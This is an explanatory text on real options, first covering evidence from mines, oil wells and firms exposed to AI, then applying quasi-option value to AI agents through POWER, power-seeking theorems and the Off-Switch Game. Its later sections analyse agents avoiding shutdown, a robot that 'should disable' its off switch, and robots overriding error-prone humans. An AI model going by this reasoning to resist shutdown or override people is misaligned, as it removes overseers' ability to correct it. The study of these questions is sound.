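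Economists can test whether firms use their options well by observing mines, which owners can close when the price of the metal falls and reopen later. Closing and reopening both cost money, so an owner should run an open mine at a loss for a while in case the price recovers, and should keep a closed mine shut until the price is well above the level that would justify running an open one. Economists use the term hysteresis for this dependence on whether the mine is already open. A more volatile price should make owners slower to close a mine and to reopen it.

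Moel and Tufano followed 285 gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997. They used company announcements and press reports to separate closures caused by low gold prices from those caused by floods, strikes or exhausted reserves. They found 86 closures and 10 reopenings for economic reasons.

The price of gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. Few of the closed mines reopened when the price recovered through late 1995. By the end of 1997, after another fall, about 20 percent were closed. The mines that closed had cash costs 12 percent higher than those of mines that never closed.

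Moel and Tufano then estimated how the probability that a mine was open depended on the gold price and on whether the mine had been open the year before. Among mines that closed at some point, a closed mine had almost no chance of reopening at $250 an ounce and was certain to reopen only when the price reached about $650. An open mine had some chance of staying open even at $150.

This is strong evidence of hysteresis, but hysteresis is weak evidence for real options because switching costs alone can produce it. Suppose it costs $3 million to close a mine and $5 million to reopen it. A manager who ignored the option to wait and recalculated the NPV every year would close the mine only to avoid expected losses of more than $3 million, and reopen it only for expected profits of more than $5 million. At prices in between, the manager would leave the mine as it was, whether open or closed.

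Volatility gives a sharper test, because it would not affect this manager's decisions. Moel and Tufano found that open mines were more likely to stay open when the gold price had been more volatile, as the theory predicts. The effect was significant at the lenient 10 percent level or better in all but one version of their analysis. Closed mines seemed less likely to reopen when volatility was high, but this effect was not statistically significant and would have been hard to detect with only ten reopenings.

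A firm's decision to close a mine also depended on how profitable its other mines and businesses were. This does not fit the standard model, in which each mine should stay open or close on its own merits. Moel and Tufano found no sign that the link came from mines being near each other, and suspected that it reflected how firms divide capital among their operations.

### Expanding copper mines

Harchaoui and Lasserre, in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, studied when Canadian copper mines added capacity and how much they added. They calculated the trigger price at which a mine should invest under the theory, and found that the mines' decisions were compatible with it. The model explained both the timing and the size of the investments well. An earlier version of the paper reports a test that rejects the NPV criterion.

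This study tests the level of the threshold, while the gold-mine study mostly tests whether decisions move in the predicted direction. A test of the level depends more on inputs such as the assumed behavior of the copper price. Harchaoui and Lasserre therefore also ran simulations in which the price tends to return to an average, and these suggested that the choice of price process was not crucial to their results.

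### Drilling for oil in Texas

Kellogg's study of oil drilling is the most detailed test of how firms respond to changes in uncertainty. A well is an irreversible investment because the owner cannot recover the money spent on labor, rig rental, steel casing and cement. The average well in the study cost about $413,000.

Kellogg studied only wells that firms drilled in old fields to reach small pools of oil that earlier wells had missed. The output of such a well typically halves within seven months, so prices in the next year or two largely determine its value. Kellogg also included only fields with a single operator. Where several firms drill in the same field, one may delay to learn from another's well or hurry to take the oil first. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* notes that economists can rarely separate these motives. The final sample had 1,150 wells, drilled between 1993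 and 2003, and 6,637 fields in which no firm drilled a new well.

Kellogg used the prices of options on oil futures to estimate how uncertain firms were about the future, because past prices are an imperfect guide. These options cost more when traders expect larger price changes, so the volatility that the market expects can be estimated from their prices.

The oil price collapsed in 1998 and had risen above its earlier level by the beginning of 2000, but drilling recovered to only about two-thirds of its earlier rate. Expected volatility had risen sharply at the end of 1998 and stayed high. Over the whole period, a one-percentage-point rise in expected volatility was associated with a 3.1 percent fall in the likelihood of drilling a given well.

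Kellogg tested whether this response was the right size by modeling a firm that chooses the best time to drill, then estimating how strongly real firms responded to volatility compared with the modeled firm. An estimate of 1 means that real firms responded as strongly as the modeled firm, and 0 means that they ignored changes in volatility.

| How Kellogg measured expected volatility | Estimated response |
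|---|---|
| Prices of options on oil futures | 1.04 |
| The same, allowing for a separate, lasting change in drilling from July 1998 | 1.06 |
| Statistical forecast from past prices | 0.55 |
| Actual volatility over the past year | 0.29 |

The first estimate is very close to the ideal, but the second is less certain than it looks because a response of 0.42 fits the data almost as well. Drilling fell and volatility rose at about the same time in 1998, and both changes lasted, so much of the evidence comes from a single episode. In the simpler analysis, the link between volatility and drilling was no longer statistically significant once Kellogg allowed for a lasting change from July 1998.

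Other factors could have reduced drilling after 1998. Kellogg considered whether the remaining sites were worse. Data from 162 wells showed no sudden drop in output, but they were too variable to rule one out. Firms might also have dismissed engineers and been unable to replace them, but this is unlikely because employment of petroleum engineers and geologists in Texas had passed its 1998 level by 2001.

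The last two rows of the table may explain why earlier studies, including the one on gold mines, found only weak effects of volatility. Those studies measured uncertainty from past price changes. If firms base their expectations on more than past prices, this measure will understate how strongly they respond to uncertainty.

Small firms drilled most of these wells, and Kellogg doubts that they solved the equations. But they had good reason to find a rule of thumb that worked. In one of Kellogg's examples, a firm that ignores high volatility drills at once and expects a profit of about $97,000, while postponing the well is worth $148,000. The firms are less likely to have learned through repeated practice, as the students did, because the median firm in the sample drilled only one of these wells in eleven years. It may, however, have drilled others elsewhere or hired experienced people.

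Kellogg's result concerns changes in the threshold, not its level. Nobody can directly observe how good the undrilled sites were, so the model has to estimate it. If every firm had demanded too much oil from a site before drilling, the model could still have fit the data by underestimating how good those sites were.

### Firms exposed to generative AI

Uncertainty is unusually easy to measure for oil and metals because they have futures markets. Most firms face uncertainty that no market prices as directly. A recent example is the uncertainty created by the spread of generative AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which economists have begun to use to test real options theory.

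Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, compared the credit spreads of US companies before and after the release, using data from 2021 to 2024. A credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand on a firm's bonds compared with US government bonds. Spreads widened more for firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI, by nearly 8 basis points (0.08 percentage points) for each standard deviation of exposure. Across the $1.74 trillion of bonds issued by highly exposed firms, this amounts to about $1.4 billion a year in extra interest.

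Yet the share values of exposed firms rose. Gandhi and colleagues explain both changes by treating generative AI as a real option to reorganize the workforce, with unknown costs and an unknown chance of success. Shareholders benefit from a wider range of outcomes because they keep the gains if the reorganization goes well. Bondholders receive a fixed payment at best, so they share mainly in the risk of failure. Prices in the options market also implied greater volatility for these firms after the release.

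These are investors' judgments about firms, not firms' own decisions. Tewari reports that a related paper by Gandhi, Kedia and others, *Awaiting the prompt?* (2026), found that firms with more exposed workforces cut investment after the release. The paper interprets the cut as waiting under uncertainty.

Exposed firms could also have invested less because they expected to lose customers to AI, because they needed less equipment, or because borrowing had become more expensive. The evidence that firms were waiting would be stronger if they cut irreversible spending more than reversible spending, and if investment recovered as the uncertainty cleared. Some firms may already have stopped waiting. Gandhi and colleagues cite the rise in technology-sector layoffs, from about 95,000 in 2024 to more than 170,000 in 2025, as evidence that firms are using the option to reorganize.

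### What managers say they do

Few firms seem to use real options theory, even if they behave roughly as it advises. Oprea and colleagues cite a 2003 guide for practitioners by Copeland and Antikarov, which reports that surveys found fewer than 30 percent of large corporations used the theory. Oprea and colleagues suggest that experienced managers may come close enough to the best timing for formal analysis to add little.

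The figure is more than twenty years old, and surveys of this kind measure only whether firms report using a named method, not whether they invest at the right time. A manager who postpones building a factory until a court rules on its permit is using the option to wait, but might answer "no" in a survey. Another might answer "yes" because the finance department tried the method on one project.

### Why firms require high returns

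Many firms approve a project only if they expect it to earn well above their cost of capital, the return that their lenders and shareholders require. By the NPV rule, they are turning down good investments. Real options theory offers a defense, because a firm that invests now gives up the option to wait and should demand a higher return in exchange.

In the earlier example of a $1 million factory, with a cost of capital of 4 percent and no expected growth, the firm should wait until yearly earnings reach $80,000 if volatility is 20 percent, or $111,000 if it is 30 percent. The best rule can therefore look like a required return of 8 or 11 percent, two to almost three times the cost of capital. A manager who had never heard of real options could follow the rule just by insisting on that return.

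But firms may demand high returns for other reasons, such as scarce capital. Suppose a firm can spend only $20 million this year and has five projects to choose from that cost $10 million each, with expected returns of 14, 11, 9, 7 and 5 percent. It will choose the first two and turn down the one that returns 9 percent, although its capital costs only 4 percent. An outsider could mistake this for caution about irreversible decisions.

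Poor incentives can also make firms reluctant to invest. Division managers may exaggerate their forecasts to get money from head office. If projects forecast to return 8 percent usually return 4, a head office that wants 4 percent will require a forecast of 8. Managers who expect more blame for a failed project than credit for a successful one may also reject risky projects that shareholders would want.

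A high required return is weak evidence that firms follow real options theory unless it varies as the theory predicts. It should be lower for equipment that the firm can easily resell and for an opportunity that is about to expire, and it should equal the cost of capital for a project that the firm must accept now or lose forever. A shortage of capital would raise the required return for all these projects alike. Whether the required return rises with uncertainty is a less useful test, because managers who fear blame would also demand more from a risky project.

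The explanations can all be true of the same firm. In the gold-mine study, closures depended on the profits of a firm's other operations, which gives some support to the idea that capital matters. The threshold formula does not include such links.

The evidence also conflicts on whether decision-makers tend to commit too early or too late. Inexperienced students invested too early, while the Texas firms adjusted their timing by about the right amount. High required returns suggest that many firms wait a long time, possibly too long. The students could not run short of capital and had no head office to persuade, so their behavior is weak evidence of how those pressures affect a company.

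Applying the same high required return to every project can also harm a firm. Suppose a firm that requires 8 percent can buy an asset for $100 million that will earn $6 million a year forever, but the offer expires today. At a 4 percent cost of capital, the asset is worth $150 million. Waiting would preserve no option, so rejecting the offer loses the firm $50 million.

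## Measuring an artificial agent's options by the states it can reach

A planner who keeps a valley wild can still choose between two futures, but flooding it leaves only one. Artificial intelligence researchers similarly describe the options of a robot or program by the states it can still reach. Some have turned this idea into a numerical measure of an agent's power. In simple cases the measure contains a quasi-option value, but it leaves out things an economist would include.

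### States, actions and rewards

The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The model specifies a reward for every state and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy assigns an action to every state.

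Imagine a robot in a building with four places, each of which is a state:

- From the hall, the robot can stay where it is, slide down a chute to the cellar, or go through a one-way door to the east room or the west room.
- From either room, it can stay or move to the other room, but it cannot return to the hall.
- From the cellar, it cannot go anywhere.

Every action here has only one possible result. If the chute sometimes jammed, the model might give the robot a 90 percent chance of reaching the cellar and a 10 percent chance of staying in the hall.

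At every step, the robot collects a reward that depends on where it is, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. If γ is 0.9, a robot that stays forever in a room with a reward of 0.8 collects 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.648 and so on, a discounted total of 8. The optimal value of a state is the highest expected discounted total that any policy can achieve from there.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines a state as reachable if the agent has a positive probability of getting to it. An action is then irreversible if the agent can no longer return to the state in which it acted. Both the chute and the doors are irreversible in this sense, but the doors leave the robot two states to choose from, while the chute leaves only one. The cellar is a terminal state, meaning every action keeps the agent there.

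This definition of irreversibility is stricter than the one economists use, because a state counts as reachable no matter how unlikely or costly it is to return to it. Whether an action is irreversible also depends on what the modeler includes in a state. If the state includes the date, every action is irreversible, because the robot can never return to an earlier date.

### The definition of POWER

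Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their measure in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[*V*∗(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state the agent is in. The other parts are as follows:

- ***R*** is a reward function, which gives a reward for every state and stands for one possible goal. *R*(*s*) is the reward for the current state. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can do nothing about it.
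- ***V*∗(*s*, γ)** is the optimal value of the current state for that reward function. It assumes that the agent knows its goal and pursues it perfectly.
- **E[ ]** is the average over many possible reward functions. The researcher chooses how likely each one is.
- **(1 − γ)/γ** converts a total into an average per step. A reward of *c* at every future step has a total value of γ*c*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by this factor gives *c* again. Without it, the measure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

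Suppose the four rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the cellar, the robot receives the cellar's reward forever, so its POWER is the average of that reward, 1/2. In the east room, it can settle in whichever room has the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers. The larger number exceeds *x* with probability 1 − *x*², and integrating this probability from 0 to 1 gives 2/3. In the hall, the robot can go to the best of all four places, so its POWER is 4/5.

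POWER depends on more than the number of reachable states. If the robot could stay in the east room but had to leave the west room after each visit, it could still reach both, but it could collect the west room's reward only every other step. With a γ of 0.9, its POWER in the east room would fall from 0.67 to 0.59.

POWER also reflects how easily the agent can reverse a move. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. Suppose a ladder let the robot climb from the cellar to the hall in one step. With a γ of 0.99, the cellar's POWER would rise from 0.5 to at least 0.79, because sliding down the chute would delay the robot by little more than a step. In the valley, free restoration similarly removed the reason to wait.

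### A quasi-option value inside POWER

This calculation, which comes from neither literature, connects the two ideas. Suppose the robot is in the east room and must soon choose one of the two rooms permanently. If it knows nothing about their rewards, either choice is worth 1/2 on average. If it learns both rewards first, it can choose the better room, which is worth 2/3 on average.

These numbers, 1/2 and 2/3, are the values of preserving without and with learning when all the benefits come after the choice. The east room's POWER therefore equals the value of preserving with learning. The quasi-option value is the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation, or 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

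The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of states, assuming that the agent can move to any of them in one step and stay there. The last column gives empowerment, an older measure of how much information an agent's actions can transmit to its later observations. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach in a given number of steps.

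| States to choose from | POWER, or value with learning | Value without learning | Quasi-option value | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 6.6 |

Empowerment keeps rising as the number of states grows, while POWER cannot exceed the highest possible reward. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines a newer measure, also in bits but based on how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals.

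In the first row, an agent that can change nothing still has a POWER of 0.5. This illustrates Oberman's (2026) objection, in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, that a measure of power should track the ability to change outcomes, not how good the reachable outcomes already are. Quasi-option value meets this requirement in the cellar, where it is zero.

The difference in POWER between the east room and the cellar is also 1/6, but only because every state has the same average reward. If the cellar's average reward were 0.6, the difference would be 0.67 − 0.6 = 0.07. This equals the quasi-option value of 0.17 minus 0.1, the amount by which the cellar's average reward exceeds that of a room chosen without knowing the rewards.

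### An agent that knows its goal

Quasi-option value applies to a single decision-maker who does not yet know what the options are worth but expects to find out. POWER instead averages over many possible agents, each of which may know its goal from the start. A robot that already knows it prefers the east room gains nothing from the option to enter the west room. In that case, the figure of 2/3 reflects the uncertainty of an outsider who has not seen the robot's goal.

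Economists have long studied the same distinction in people's choices. *Closure operators* (2022) illustrates David Kreps's 1979 model of a "preference for flexibility" with two diners. Alice knows which dish she likes best, so adding dishes to a menu that already includes it does not make the menu more attractive to her. Bob is not sure which dish he will prefer, so he wants the longer menu.

Bob is uncertain about his own tastes, and the planner in the valley is uncertain about the world. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) lists both kinds of uncertainty as reasons to value flexibility. The calculation is the same for both, because it depends only on what each option may turn out to be worth.

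An artificial agent can be in Bob's position if its designers have not yet told it exactly what they want. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an agent that starts with only a probability distribution over reward functions and learns the true one later. They compare it to an Uber driver without a customer, who may drive to a place within easy reach of many likely customers.

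They prove that the agent's expected value is the average reward it collects before it learns its goal, plus the discounted POWER of the state it is in when it learns. If the robot waits in the two rooms and collects *n* rewards before it can use the news, its discounted average reward per step is

(1 − γⁿ) × ½ + γⁿ × ⅔ = ½ + γⁿ/6

The second term is the quasi-option value of 1/6, discounted for the delay. With a γ of 0.9, it is worth 0.15 if the robot can use the information after one step and 0.06 if it has to wait ten steps. POWER measures the benefit of keeping options open for this agent, unlike for one that already knows its goal.

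### The cost of waiting

Even an agent that will learn its goal later should not always go where its POWER is highest. Suppose again that the cellar has an average reward of 0.6, and that the robot has to leave the hall now. The rooms have more POWER than the cellar, 0.67 compared with 0.6, but the robot earns an average of only 0.5 per step in the rooms until it learns its goal.

| Rewards collected before the robot can use the news | Rooms, average per step | Cellar, average per step | Better choice |
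|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Rooms |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 | Rooms |
| 5 | 0.598 | 0.60 | Cellar |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Cellar |

POWER is the same in every row because it leaves out what the agent gives up while it waits. Quasi-option value also leaves this out, whereas real option value subtracts it.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli identify two cases in which the agent can ignore one side of the trade-off. If every state has the same average reward, the agent should seek the highest expected POWER at the time it learns its goal, discounted for the delay. If every state has the same POWER, it should seek the highest average reward until it learns its goal.

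### When more states add nothing

The figure of 1/6 depends on the two rooms' rewards being independent. If the rewards are always equal, learning them cannot improve the robot's choice, so the quasi-option value is zero, although the robot can still reach two states. If the rewards always add up to 1, so that one room is good when the other is bad, the better room is worth 3/4 on average and the quasi-option value rises to 1/4.

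POWER also gives the right answer in these cases, provided that the researcher's distribution of reward functions reflects the link between the rooms' rewards. Counting states is a mistake, as is assuming for convenience that their rewards are independent. Suppose the robot could switch a light on and off in the cellar. Treating the lit and dark cellar as separate states with independent rewards would raise the cellar's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, even if the light made no difference to anyone.

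In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses a larger example to criticize arguments that count states. The example replaces the single state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If 99 such states had independent rewards, the agent's POWER there would be 0.99. But a sensible agent would value them all about equally, so its POWER would be close to that of a single state.

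Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the chosen distribution. If the only possible goal is to be in the cellar, for example, the cellar has more POWER than the rooms. To reduce this dependence, they take any distribution and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the cellar and the two rooms have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in some order. The cellar has more POWER in the two orders that give it the highest reward, and the rooms have more in the other four. Counting reassignments shows which state has more POWER in most of them, but not that they are all equally likely for a real agent.

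Reachable states can also be useless to an agent that does not know how to reach them. Some policy would pick the winning ticket in any lottery, but we would not say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best one that exists. In one of their examples, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but two are almost impossible to find. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 0.5. Its POWER rises to 0.75 when it can find three states, and to 0.83 when it can find all five.

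### Why many situations have no ranking

Graham-Tomasi defined flexibility by comparing sets of options directly, which avoids having to choose a distribution. If the robot cares only about where it ends up, the hall is at least as good as the east room whatever the robot's goal, because it can reach every final place from the hall that it can reach from the room. But this method cannot rank the east room against the cellar. The robot can reach two final places from the room and only one from the cellar, but if it wants to end up in the cellar, it is better off there.

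Oberman shows that this problem is general. One state's set of possible futures includes another's if and only if an agent can do at least as well from the first state for every possible goal. Any numerical measure that never falls when options are added will agree with this ranking by inclusion, so two such measures can disagree only about pairs of states where neither set includes the other. A single number such as POWER can rank those pairs too, but only because the researcher has supplied the distribution of goals.

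Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether some complete ranking could at least predict which situation an agent with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney makes weak assumptions about the goals, mainly that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent values. The proof that no such ranking exists uses a choice between two kinds of influence over a lottery. With four possible outcomes, the choices are:

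- **Remove one outcome.** The agent rules out any one outcome, and the other three have a probability of 1/3 each.
- **Favor one outcome.** The agent raises the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

| How the agent values the four outcomes | Remove one | Favor one |
|---|---|---|
| Three are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
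| Independent values between 0 and 1 (average) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please, as in the first row, mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Whichever situation a ranking puts first, it will wrongly predict one agent's choice. The last row, which is not part of Tarsney's proof, shows that an average can conceal this disagreement. It gives the two situations the same score, although each agent would strongly prefer a different one.

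Some comparisons hold for every goal. Tarsney points out that free information never reduces the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore it. Quasi-option value cannot be negative for the same reason. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty is also in at least as good a position as any other, whatever it wants. Tarsney expects that arguments about power will best predict the behavior of agents with a real chance of getting close to that position.

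In most choices, each action rules out something that another would allow. This is true even of the dam. A planner who preserves the valley can still build in ten years, but can never recover what the dam would have earned in that decade. The planner therefore has to compare the value of the options that each choice rules out.

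## Predicting whether an AI agent will avoid irreversible commitments

The government in the valley example waits because it expects news that could change its decision. Whether an AI agent has the same reason to wait depends on who is uncertain and what they are uncertain about.

- **The agent is sure of its goal and its world.** No news could change its choice, so learning gives it no reason to wait. It may still delay if acting later pays better.
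- **The agent expects to learn about its goal or its world.** It is in the government's position, and keeping options open has a quasi-option value.
- **Only an observer is uncertain.** The agent knows what it wants, so learning is again worth nothing to it. The observer can still ask which choice most possible goals would favor.

Suppose a robot must leave the hall of a building now. It can take the chute to the cellar, which cuts off access to the east and west rooms, or go through the door to the east room and from there to the west room. The direct door to the west room is locked. If the robot already knows that the cellar has the highest reward, it loses no reward by giving up access to the rooms.

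If the robot will learn the rewards later, its best choice depends on its discount factor γ. In the earlier example, the cellar's average reward was 0.6, and the rooms were worth ½ + γⁿ/6 per step to a robot that collected *n* rewards before it could use the information. The rooms are therefore better only if γⁿ is above 0.6. This requires a discount factor above 0.6 if the robot can use the information after one step, and above 0.95 if it has to wait ten steps.

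Suppose the robot knows all three rewards, but an observer knows only that they are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To the observer, the probability that the robot takes the chute is ½ − γ/6. A robot that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) is equally likely to go either way. A robot that hardly discounts (γ close to 1) takes the chute only if the cellar is the best of the three places, which has a probability of one third. The 1/6 is the quasi-option value of the two rooms from the earlier calculation, but here it changes the observer's forecast and does not benefit the robot.

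### Why keeping options open tends to be optimal

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. At any discount factor, one action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as another if two conditions hold:

- The futures available after the first action contain a copy of those available after the second.
- The agent can reach the states that lie behind the two actions only by taking one of those actions now.

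A future here is a list of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future in the second set into one in the first. In the building, swapping the labels "cellar" and "east room" turns "the cellar forever" into "the east room forever", which the robot can choose if it goes through the door. The chute leads to only one future, so its set can't contain a copy of the door's set.

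This symmetry condition is strict. If the robot had to cross a corridor before reaching the rooms, no swap would turn "the cellar forever" into a future that starts in the corridor, and the proposition would not apply. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. This version compares only the places where the agent can end up. Such agents tend to avoid any single terminal state if they could end up in several other places. Shutdown is usually a terminal state in these models, so the result applies to it.

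"For most reward functions" again refers to counting the ways the rewards can be reassigned, this time by which action each one favors. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, if the discount factor is above 0.5, the door is better in four of the six orders and the chute in the other two. If the discount factor is below 0.5, each is better in three, because the robot will no longer pass through an east room worth 0.1 to reach a west room worth 0.9. The proposition allows such ties.

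An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for most goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are independent, the second move is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the higher-POWER state is a detour for most goals.

### From most goals to one agent

An agent pursues its own goal, even when most rearrangements of that goal would favor something else. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, although most rearrangements of its values would lead it to stay on. Counting rearrangements is useful for prediction only if the agent was equally likely to end up with any of the rearranged goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is doubtful, because designers try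 to choose good reward functions.

Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent that values keeping its options open may likewise value other things more.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument from optimal agents to many less capable ones. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) then applied it to trained agents. The second paper considers every goal for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent may have learned to reach the coin or just to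 reach the end.

Their proof places the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue:

1. Suppose the agent has a goal that makes shutdown the best choice.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit again and again. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training behavior equally well.
3. The agent now does better by continuing, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. In this model, it would collect the reward for shutdown only once.

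If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine states give at least 90 percent. Heavy discounting reduces *n*, because a state counts only if the agent's discounted number of visits to it is greater than one. For a state that is ten steps away and where the agent can then stay, the discount factor has to be above about 0.82 for the state to count.

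The most important simplifying assumption that Krakovna and Kramar list is that training picks a goal at random from all the compatible ones. If training favors the goal that the designers intended, the true share could be much lower. Thorstad's Dreamland objection also applies here, because the number *n* depends on how finely the modeler divides the world into states.

### Weaker conclusions about unknown goals

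Two philosophers have asked how much an observer can predict about an agent's choices without modelling states and rewards. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, however complicated the consequences.

A bias appears when one choice leads to others. In Gallow's example, the agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, the agent takes the first only if it prefers that prize to all the other nine, so it has a 90 percent chance of waiting. Discounting weakens the bias toward waiting. If the prizes are worth independent amounts between 0 and 1, the chance of waiting falls to 64 percent with a daily discount factor of 0.9, and to 27 percent with a factor of 0.5.

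A bias toward having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, toward keeping one's current desires, but no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

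Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most agents would seek power, and proves several results about when they would. They concern the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about:

- If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it.
- If the first situation extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. It would even accept a small risk to get there.
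- If the first situation offers more lotteries but not the same ones, the agent may be no more likely to choose it.

Survival meets the first condition if a living agent can always get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. The apparent conflict with Gallow comes from a difference in how outcomes are described. Tarsney's agent cares only about the final outcome, while Gallow's can care about how it came about, so for Gallow's agent being alive and idle is not the same as being dead.

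Both accounts apply to an agent whose goals are unknown. An observer who knows an agent's goals even roughly may predict its behavior better from them than from any general bias.

### The off switch as an option

An agent that is uncertain about its own goal has a reason to keep some options open. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is not sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. The plan is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth zero.

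If the human always decides correctly, letting them decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without the human's decision, the robot can get only max(E[*U*], 0). The gain from deferring is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is the quasi-option value formula, with the human replacing the survey. If *U* is equally likely to be 2 or −1, acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. Deferring is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so the gain is 0.5. This gain, like quasi-option value, cannot be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare it to the value of information.

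The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and as the human makes more mistakes. Suppose the robot believes the plan is good with probability *p*, and the human decides wrongly with probability *e*. If *p* is at least one third, the gain is 1 − *p* − *e*(1 + *p*).

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Gain if the human never errs | Gain if the human errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
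|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.5% |

A robot that is 99 percent sure should override a human who errs more than once in 200 decisions. Overriding the human is reasonable for a self-driving car with a toddler on board, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced.

In their own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

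σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow a plan when the plan's value rises slightly. If the human pressed the switch at random, the first term would be zero and the robot would have no reason to defer.

Delay also reduces the value of deferring. In the example with even odds, if the human takes *n* steps to answer and the robot discounts by 0.9 per step, deferring is worth 0.9ⁿ. The robot should defer if the answer takes six steps or fewer, but at seven the value of deferring falls below the 0.5 from acting at once.

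Uncertainty alone does not make a robot defer. If it will learn nothing more, it can replace the uncertain reward with its average and act on that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because it would then be of little use.

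### Whose options count

Turner and colleagues apply their results to a vase and an off switch. A robot crossing a room can usually be expected to avoid breaking the vase, because a broken vase leaves fewer futures available. For the same reason, it can usually be expected to avoid being shut down. The robot is protecting its own options in both cases, though people would welcome the first behavior and worry about the second.

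The conclusion about the off switch changes if the options belong to the human.

| Robot's action | Effect on the robot's options | Effect on the human's options |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | Fewer | Fewer |
| Allows shutdown | Fewer | Kept |
| Disables the off switch | Kept | Fewer |

Suppose a robot is certain of its goal, a plan would advance that goal by 2, and a human with an off switch will stop the plan half the time. Deferring to the human is worth 1 to the robot and disabling the switch is worth 2, so the robot should disable it. The same switch was worth 0.5 to the human in the earlier example. A robot that cares about the environment only because it may need it later can therefore be careful with vases and still resist shutdown.

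The conflict is weaker if shutdown is reversible. If people can quickly restart the robot with the same goal, shutdown only delays it, and a patient robot loses little. A restart with a different goal would still be a loss by the robot's current standards.

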